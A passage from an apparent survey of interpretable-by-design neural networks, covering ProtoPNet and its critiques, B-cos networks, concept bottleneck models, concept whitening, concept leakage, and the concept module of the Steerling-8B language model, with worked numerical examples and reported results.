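The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, while squared distances of 0.01, 1 and 10 give scores of 4.6, 0.7 and 0.1. Only close matches therefore score highly. ProtoPNet keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. For each species, a final linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores.

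For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head of that species with a score of 6.5, and the wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.4. The classifier multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds the results to get the total for the species. A user can read the calculation line by line and see the pair of image patches behind each score.

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together from a loss with three terms:

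loss = classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The clustering term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its species, averaged over all training images. Reducing it pulls at least one patch of every woodpecker image towards a woodpecker prototype. The separation term, Sep, is the negative of the same average calculated with prototypes of other species, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes. If an image's smallest squared distance is 0.2 to a prototype of its own species and 1.5 to a prototype of any other species, it contributes 0.2 to Clst and −1.5 to Sep. During this stage, the final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

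At this point a prototype is just a vector, with no image to show. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of its species. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph, which the network can display. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the scores of the top two classes are far enough apart. With ten prototypes for each species, their formula requires a gap of at least 13.9 points, so the guarantee applies only to confident predictions.

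In the last stage, only the final weights change. A penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments like "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

Training requires species labels but no labels for heads or wings. On cropped photographs, the accuracy depended on the backbone:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
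| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet raised accuracy with the weakest backbones and lowered it by up to 3.5 points with the others, so the best single ProtoPNet was about two points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but made the score sheet three times as long.

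### Do the matching patches look alike?

ProtoPNet's explanation, "this looks like that", is informative only if patches that are close together in the network's space also look alike to people, and for the same reasons. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that neither condition is guaranteed.

The "head on stomach" experiment used correctly classified photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. It changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale to move the best match somewhere else. People couldn't see the changes, but the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher score than before. In a systematic test on 200 images, pixel changes moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34.

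Carefully designed noise can fool almost any neural network, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result isn't very surprising. Their other experiment is more worrying because its conditions could arise by accident. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. The three networks they trained reached 80–82% accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression. On the original test photographs, accuracy fell to 45–50%, and the similarity scores of the top prototypes dropped sharply.

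The networks had evidently learned to use compression traces to tell species apart. But a user would have seen one bird's wing next to another, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered. This is another example of concept leakage, but with pictures instead of written labels.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Training on images with adversarial noise cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. Compressing random training images of every species worked much better. Accuracy was then 75–78% with or without compression, and the similarity scores became steadier, but not entirely stable. This fix is easy to apply, but someone has to know about the problem in advance. They presented their work as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

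Later work measured how often prototypes fail on ordinary photographs. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) used a bird dataset in which people had marked 15 body parts. It counted a prototype as consistent if the area it matched contained the same body part in at least 80% of the test images of its species. Only 15–32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending on the backbone, even though the test was lenient, since the matched area was 72 by 72 pixels and could contain several parts at once.

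One reason is that the backbone's deep layers mix information from different parts of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet computes similarity near the end of the network, where each of the 49 vectors can depend on a large part of the image. The highlighted patch might show a wing while the vector also reflects the branch behind the bird.

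Huang and colleagues addressed this by training deep feature maps to preserve the spatial pattern of shallow ones, which stay closer to the pixels. They also changed the last layer so that each prototype counts only towards its own species. These and other changes raised consistency to 57–72%. Accuracy also rose, to 82.5–86.5%, and exceeded that of the ordinary networks on every backbone. Better explanations did not reduce accuracy here, perhaps because a network that compares heads with stomachs is also more likely to misidentify birds.

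How much prototypes help people is less clear. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran studies with 50 participants each. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations found 73% of its correct predictions convincing, but also 54% of its wrong ones. In another task, participants saw explanations for four unnamed candidate species and had to pick the right one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 25%. *HIVE* also found no statistically significant relationship between ProtoPNet's similarity scores and people's own similarity ratings, although the test was too small to rule one out.

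These comparisons may be unfair to ProtoPNet. *HIVE* simplified its explanations and hid the similarity scores, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the simplified version differs from how the network reaches its decision. It also considers fine-grained similarity ratings unreliable because similarity is so vague. But neither objection explains why people found so many wrong predictions convincing.

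The closest thing to a reply from the ProtoPNet team is a redesign in *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), co-written by original team members Chen and Cynthia Rudin. The paper accepts that a single pair of patches is ambiguous. If the network matches two blue wings, a user can't tell whether colour or shape mattered. The redesign replaces each prototype with a ball, defined by a centre and a radius, and gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity score. The network can then show several training patches for one prototype, and the user can look for what they have in common. If all of them are blue but only some are wings, colour probably mattered.

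Accuracy stayed about the same. In a user study, people used the explanations to try to work out which of two species the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with the new version and 51.5% with ProtoPNet. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the new version helps, but only modestly. It also addresses only the complaint about ambiguity. If all the patches in a ball share a trace of compression that people can't see, looking at more of them won't reveal it.

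Grad-CAM made heatmaps like CAM's available without changing the network, and later work did the same for prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) obtains prototypes from ordinarily trained classifiers. On four backbones, it reports consistency scores 4–9 points higher than those of the earlier prototype networks it was compared with. If this result holds up, much of the benefit of prototypes doesn't depend on training a network around them.

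### B-cos networks: weights that resemble what they detect

CAM and ProtoPNet keep an ordinary convolutional backbone, so they explain the output only in terms of the last feature maps. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) instead changes the basic unit used throughout the network.

An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by its inputs x and adds up the products. The result equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. It can be large because the weights point in the same direction as the input, or merely because the weights are large. A B-cos unit rules out large weights by scaling w to length one, and it weakens the response to poorly aligned inputs by raising the cosine to a power B:

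output = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

Take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weights w = (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 = 0.6. A linear unit outputs 5 × 0.6 = 3, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. If the weights were (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as x, both units would output 5. Poor alignment therefore reduces the output of a B-cos unit more than that of a linear unit, and a B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input.

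To classify a woodpecker confidently, the network must give it a high score for "woodpecker", which requires units in every layer to align well with their inputs. Training therefore turns the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of woodpeckers. In an ordinary classifier, the best weights are those that separate woodpeckers from the other classes, and they need not look like a woodpecker.

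The other advantage is that the whole network reduces to a single linear map for each input. In the example, the output of 1.8 is also the cosine times the linear output, 0.6 × 3. The cosine is fixed once the input is known, so for this input the unit behaves like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A second unit with weights (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8, so it behaves like a linear unit with weights (0, 0.8) and outputs 3.2.

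Now feed these into a unit in the next layer with weights (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between (1.8, 3.2) and these weights is 0.991, so the unit behaves like a linear unit with weights (0.595, 0.793) and gives 3.61. Multiplying through the two layers gives a weight of 0.595 × 0.6 = 0.357 for the first input and 0.793 × 0.8 = 0.635 for the second. The output is therefore

0.357 × 3 + 0.635 × 4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61.

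The first input contributed 1.07 and the second 2.54, which add up to the entire output. The same multiplication works for a hundred layers, and for an image it gives the contribution of every pixel. The network as a whole can still be nonlinear because a different image produces different cosines and so a different linear map.

For this to work, Böhle and colleagues removed batch normalisation, ReLUs and max pooling from the networks they converted, and the layers have no bias terms. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains that a bias adds something to the output that can't be attributed to any part of the input, so the linear map would no longer be a complete summary.

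B-cos networks need both the reduction to a linear map, which makes their explanations faithful, and the pressure towards alignment, which makes them readable. An ordinary ReLU network also becomes linear once the input is fixed, apart from its biases, because each ReLU either passes a number on or multiplies it by zero. Its map is just as accurate, but people usually can't make sense of it. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, also notes that the weights of a ReLU network at a given input don't generally show what the network has aligned with.

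Böhle and colleagues adjusted that pressure by changing B. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while the explanations became visibly clearer and located objects better. Few methods let researchers control the trade-off between explainability and accuracy with a single number.

On ImageNet, they converted four well-known architectures and trained them from scratch:

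| Architecture | Ordinary network | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet-121 also reached 74.4%. The comparison slightly favors B-cos, because each converted unit contains two sets of weights and passes on the larger result. The extra arithmetic also made the B-cos networks up to 60% slower to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

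Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations by arranging nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and measuring how much of the explanation for each class fell on the image of that class. The B-cos maps came close to a perfect score. They beat every post-hoc method tested on the same networks, including Grad-CAM, and no post-hoc method applied to the ordinary versions did better. But the grids contained only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, and telling apart images of different classes is easier than finding the relevant part of a single image.

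Chest X-rays are a harder case. In one comparison in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the built-in B-cos maps scored 13.2% for how precisely they picked out the annotated regions. Grad-CAM on an ordinary network scored 14.1%, and a B-cos variant designed to remove visual artefacts scored 16.2%. Grad-CAM scored much higher than both B-cos versions on overlap between the map and the region. The built-in maps describe the network's arithmetic exactly, but they don't have to match the area a doctor would mark.

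Unlike CAM, B-cos can also explain units in the middle of a network, since each has its own linear map back to the pixels. In layer 87 of the DenseNet, Böhle and colleagues found neurons that responded to wheels, faces and eyes across different colours, sizes and poses. They checked the top 100 images for each neuron they presented, but didn't estimate how many of the layer's neurons were this clear. Several responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they are more common in some classes than others. This shortcut was visible because people can see watermarks, whereas ProtoPNet's users could not see the similar shortcut in the compression experiment.

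Böhle and colleagues left transformers for later work. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended B-cos networks to them, and other researchers did the same for prototype networks. A map of pixels doesn't show what the network recognised in them, so *FaCT* (2025) inserts sparse autoencoders without bias terms into a B-cos network. A user can then trace exactly how much each pixel contributed to a feature and each feature to the class, although the features have no names.

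## Layers tied to concepts that people have named

Some researchers choose named concepts first and then train a network to use them, rather than naming its features after training. Researchers tried this with faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a modern network could use named concepts and lose little or no accuracy.

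### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of concepts, such as "red crown" and "striped back", from an image x, ĉ = g(x). The second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). To convert an existing network, an engineer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that compares each unit with its concept label. Every training image therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer, but new images need neither.

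Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict answers from the true concept labels. Only after training does f receive g's predictions.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint: both parts learn together by minimising (answer loss) + λ · (concept loss). A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves its answers.

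They tested all three on two tasks. In the first, the network had to grade the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points from a study and ten concepts that radiologists also rely on, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second task used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes like wing colour and beak shape.

| Network | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
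|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues got its last figure by training linear classifiers on its activations. These classifiers made almost three times as many mistakes as the concept units. This is a good argument for deep explanation over post-hoc explanation when people already know which concepts they want.

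Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy in grading knee arthritis, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. In identifying bird species, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The difference makes sense because doctors define the arthritis grade partly by these concepts, while nobody defines a bird species by 112 attributes.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species the same kind of background throughout training, then shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the network is less likely to associate it with one of them.

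### Correcting a concept

A person who sees a wrong concept can change it and let f recompute the answer. Suppose a simplified bird network uses two concepts and computes these scores:

- downy woodpecker = 3 × (red crown) + 2 × (striped back)
- black-and-white warbler = −1 × (red crown) + 3 × (striped back)

In one photograph, leaves hide most of the bird's head. The network gives "red crown" a probability of 0.1 and "striped back" 0.9. The warbler therefore scores 2.6 and the woodpecker 2.1, so the network predicts a warbler. A birdwatcher who can see the red crown sets that concept to 1. The woodpecker's score rises to 4.8, the warbler's falls to 1.7, and the prediction changes to woodpecker.

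Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy improved little until several groups of attributes were corrected, partly because the simulation chose the groups at random. These results are somewhat optimistic because a real expert would sometimes be wrong.

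The effect of correcting concepts depended on the training method. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second part had been trained on true concept labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when given the correct values, which suggests that its units no longer represented the concepts they were labeled with. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is a drawback because a linear last step makes Guide Labs' condition of agreement hold exactly.

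### Concept whitening

With a bottleneck, the network computes its whole answer from the named concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a less restrictive change that ties some of a layer's axes to named concepts and leaves the rest free.

Their method replaces a batch normalisation layer. Batch normalisation standardises each feature map separately, so the maps can still be correlated. Suppose a layer has two standardised units with a correlation of 0.8, and pictures of aeroplanes produce average activations of (2, 1) while pictures of beds produce (1, 2). The directions are only 37 degrees apart, so the concepts look similar although they are unrelated.

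Whitening removes the correlation. If z is the vector of activations, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix, whitening computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

In the example, one suitable W gives the new coordinates 0.527 × (z₁ + z₂) and 1.581 × (z₂ − z₁). Aeroplanes move to (1.58, −1.58) and beds to (1.58, 1.58), which are 90 degrees apart.

Neither concept lies on an axis yet. But whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the layer is free to choose a convenient one. It applies a rotation matrix Q, whose columns q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes. Training chooses Q to maximise

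(average of q₁ᵀψ(z) over aeroplane pictures) + (average of q₂ᵀψ(z) over bed pictures) + …

while keeping the axes perpendicular. Here, a turn of 45 degrees puts aeroplanes at (2.24, 0) and beds at (0, 2.24). Real concepts don't line up this neatly.

Training alternates between the two goals, learning the main task with Q fixed and updating Q after every 20 batches with everything else fixed. After training, the layer uses stored averages of μ and W, as in batch normalisation.

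Whitening standardises a layer as fully as batch normalisation does, so an engineer can replace batch normalisation with whitening in a trained network and keep the remaining weights. After the swap, the networks needed only one more pass through the training data. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the accuracy of four networks changed by −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, went from 54.7% to 54.9%.

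Whitening made the concepts much easier to separate. Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with whitening. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts instead lowered it only to 0.85, so good concept predictions do not guarantee well-separated representations.

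A layer may be too shallow to recognise the concept that one of its axes is named after. The second layer can't recognise aeroplanes, so the pictures with the highest values on its "aeroplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. Chen and colleagues also concede that full decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as aeroplanes and sky. The experiments named only three or seven axes at a time, so most of the information that reached the output still had no description.

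### The leakage objection

Madsen and colleagues mention a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Imagine a network that shortlists job applicants using this unit. The case against trusting the label has four steps:

1. The unit's output is a graded number. It might be 0.95 for one applicant who plays sports and 0.75 for another.
2. The number depends on more than whether the concept is present. If most of the sporty applicants in the training data were men, the unit may be more confident about men. Say it averages 0.95 for sporty men and 0.75 for sporty women.
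3. The next layer learns to use whatever helps it predict the answer. If past employers preferred men, it might learn the score 10 × (sports) − 8.5 and shortlist anyone above zero. Sporty men then score +1 and sporty women −1.
4. The unit's contribution to the answer is therefore not the contribution of sports. Everyone in this example plays sports, and the network has sorted them by gender.

No ordinary test of the unit would reveal this, because 0.95 and 0.75 both count as a correct "yes". If someone confirms that a woman plays sports by changing 0.75 to 1, her score rises to +1.5 and she makes the shortlist, even though the original "yes" was already right.

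Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had blamed joint training, which rewards the concept units for helping with the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the problem also occurs when the units are never rewarded for this. They trained concept units for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on pictures of handwritten digits that included neither digit, so the true labels were always "no" and could not help tell the pictures apart. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on the units' outputs, could tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, and a graded output preserves the difference.

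Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the network had units for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer half the time and leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly otherwise, so accuracy based on them alone cannot exceed 75%. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% because its units for the two concepts also encoded information about the third.

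Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage after concept whitening, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely.

Leakage can be dangerous in medicine. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, imagine a network that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the network's concepts. If the value for "tumour grade" also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that the network uses to recommend treatment.

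### Hard values and penalties

The simplest response is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the next layer. In the shortlisting example, every sporty applicant then scores +1.5, and the difference between men and women disappears. Parisini and colleagues consider such hard bottlenecks free of leakage by definition if the two parts are also trained independently.

Rounding concept values to yes or no helps, but the rounded values can still carry unintended information. If the "sports" unit misses sporty women more often than sporty men, its mistakes carry information about gender. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested 100 meaningless concepts, each recording only which side of a random boundary a picture of a digit fell on. The hard, yes-or-no values predicted whether the digit was even with 78% accuracy, and the graded values with 92%. A hard bottleneck's accuracy therefore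 doesn't prove that its concepts are relevant.

An orthogonality loss penalises concepts whose directions in activation space are not perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies one to directions that researchers find after training, and warns that too heavy a penalty will probably produce perpendicular directions that fail to represent their concepts. A more basic limitation for reducing leakage is that the loss can separate "sports" from "gender" only if gender has its own direction, and hidden information usually has none. Even if it does, the whitening experiment suggests that perpendicular axes can share information.

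Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim to reduce the variation itself with a penalty that pulls a unit's value towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. The "sporty" unit should then have a value near 3 for all sporty applicants, leaving little variation that could encode gender. The network also adds random noise to each value, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

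To measure leakage, they withheld some known properties from the concept list and calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the true concept labels would reveal. The table gives results for pictures of simple objects, where the task was to name the shape, and for birds.

| Network | Objects: leakage | Objects: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
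|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard values, one concept predicted after another | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so a bottleneck that passes on only those concepts should do badly on the first task. The standard bottleneck got 99.9% right, which means nearly all of its success came from leaked information. Rounding the activations stopped this information from reaching the answer, but the activations before rounding contained no less of it.

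The penalty reduced leakage in the activations themselves, though less so in photographs. On birds, the medium setting removed about a quarter of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strong setting only reduced leakage from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

Corrections worked better in networks with less leakage. In standard bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes led to more wrong answers. Hard values reduced this problem, and networks with a low or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections. On a dataset of animals where every network leaked little, the methods performed almost equally.

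### Side channels for what the list leaves out

If the concept list is incomplete, a network without leakage has to be less accurate. Many researchers therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that also feed into the answer. They hope the missing information will pass through these units and leave the named units free of leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding one free unit in their problem with the missing third concept. The unit didn't reliably learn that concept, and the named units still leaked. Koh and colleagues had foreseen that a side channel might carry its own version of "red crown", so that correcting the named unit would no longer correct everything the network uses.

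Recent work tries to measure and limit the side channel's influence. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a score, the share of inputs whose predicted answer stays the same when the side channel is removed. With 1,000 independent test images, the chance that the estimated score is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A high score suggests that the model's answers rarely depend on the side channel, but it doesn't rule out leakage inside the named units.

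*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the side channel with dropout, which switches off random units during training. This slows the channel's learning, so the network relies more on concepts. Networks with almost no dropout relied on concepts too little to meet the paper's threshold for interpretability. Networks with 10% dropout fell below it once about 40% of the concepts were missing. Side channels therefore seem most trustworthy when the concept list is already fairly complete and they are least needed.

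Low leakage alone can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than its true value did. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. An energy-based design, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, scored only 0.002, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. In Guide Labs' terms, this is a failure of nativeness.

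*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a network can't identify reptiles well from a list that lacks "scales" unless that information gets through some other way. Nor can a network without leakage fully explain the right answer, because part of the reason is missing from its vocabulary. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the network stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the network to give the right answer when all its concepts have been corrected.

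This is a strong argument against judging networks by leakage alone, but responding well to corrections is too weak a test of an explanation. The shortlisting network could pass it and still sort uncorrected applicants by gender under the name "sports". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting extra information about the answer if researchers control it well but rejecting any leakage from one concept into another.

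### The cost of labels

Labelling 112 attributes in 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. The bird labels were also noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", including those whose wings weren't visible. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also trains the unit to infer wing colour from the species, although the model is supposed to predict the species from attributes such as wing colour.

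Labels take less work to collect where experts already record the concepts, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis. Concept whitening also needs less labelling, because the examples of each concept can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues cropped their examples from a public collection of photographs with labelled objects.

Since then, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes, image-text models have removed the need to label every image by hand. The most widely used is CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors that are close together when they match. A photograph's similarity to the phrase "a bird with a red crown" can then serve as its score for that concept. A language model can also write the list of phrases. Almudévar and colleagues, for example, took their CIFAR-10 concepts from a list of 143 attributes that other researchers had generated with GPT-3.

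Cheaper labels don't prevent leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit called "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male". The paper proposes a check that works with any source of labels. For the concepts least related to the answer, it compares how well their true values and their predicted values predict that answer. If the predicted values do better, the units probably contain extra information. The check still requires trustworthy concept labels for some images, so some human involvement is still needed.

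Espinosa Zarlenga points out that bottlenecks with automatic labels tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete too. They also need concepts that people can put into words and a model that already covers the subject. Relying on both is reasonable for red crowns, but much less so for specialised medical images, where expert labels are expensive and mistakes matter most.

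## A concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model

A list of concepts for ordinary text has to be much longer than a list of bird attributes. Guide Labs compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled the training text automatically and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to use the labels. The company released the model's weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues later published a full technical account.

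### How Atlas labels the training text

Guide Labs calls its labelling system Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. **Tagging.** Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. An existing language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. For a passage about Pokémon games, they included "video-games" and "shiny-mechanics", as well as "informative" for the tone.
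2. **Clustering.** This produced 14 million different tags. An algorithm sorted them into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000. Mistral then named the others, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732.
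3. **Labelling.** Guide Labs trained a small classifier on 2.3 million of the chunks and ran it on the whole training corpus, 11 billion chunks with 1.5 trillion tokens.

The classifier's labels, which Steerling learned from, were less accurate than the concepts derived directly from the tags. Mistral rated how relevant concepts were to their chunks from 1 to 5, where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 means "moderately present". The concepts derived from the tags averaged 3.50, and the classifier's labels averaged 2.94. People gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's on small samples, so Mistral may have been a little strict.

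In the human study described earlier, annotators preferred Mistral's names for concepts to names other people wrote. The advantage was over 0.5 points when the words associated with a concept were fairly coherent, and 0.2 points when they weren't. This suggests Mistral was naming real patterns, since a model that invented plausible names should do equally well in both cases. The comparison supports the naming method, but it was too small to provide much evidence about any particular label.

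### From the backbone to the output

Steerling's backbone is a transformer with 32 layers. It is a diffusion language model, which means it generates text by filling in masked tokens. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. In an ordinary language model, the backbone's final vector for each position, h, goes straight to the output head, which computes a logit for every word. Steerling has a concept module in between, which splits h into three parts:

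- k̂, the known part. The module computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 labelled concepts, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results.
- û, the unknown part. The module does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model discovers in training.
- ε = h − k̂ − û, the residual.

The output head receives the sum k̂ + û + ε. As in the earlier woodpecker example, the head is linear, so the logit of a word with weights W is exactly

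k̂·W + û·W + ε·W,

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to read.

The three parts would add up to h exactly even if the concepts were bad, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose h is (3, 1) and the weights for "woodpecker" are (0.5, 1), which gives a logit of 2.5. The unlabelled concepts contribute (0.8, 0.8) to h. The table compares a sensible labelled concept with an absurd one.

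| Labelled concept | Its vector times its activation | Residual | Logit from the labelled concept | Logit from unlabelled concepts | Logit from the residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | (1.8, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Tax law | (0, −1) | (2.2, 1.2) | −1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Anyone could write an equally exact sum for an ordinary model, using any list of directions. If nobody edits a concept, deleting Steerling's concept module would leave every output the same, as with an attached sparse autoencoder. An edit changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would cancel the edit. Steerling therefore meets Guide Labs' condition of nativeness only in a weak sense. It still counts as deep explanation, because training with the module changes h. The explanation's value depends on what that training achieved.

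A short forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes the related objection that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

### The training losses

Guide Labs trained the backbone and the concept module together, using the sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
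- The concept loss compares the activations of labelled concepts with Atlas's labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where k₁, k₂ and so on are its activations at the masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.86.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the chunk's true concepts. This leaves less for the residual.
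- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that unlabelled concepts don't duplicate labelled ones.

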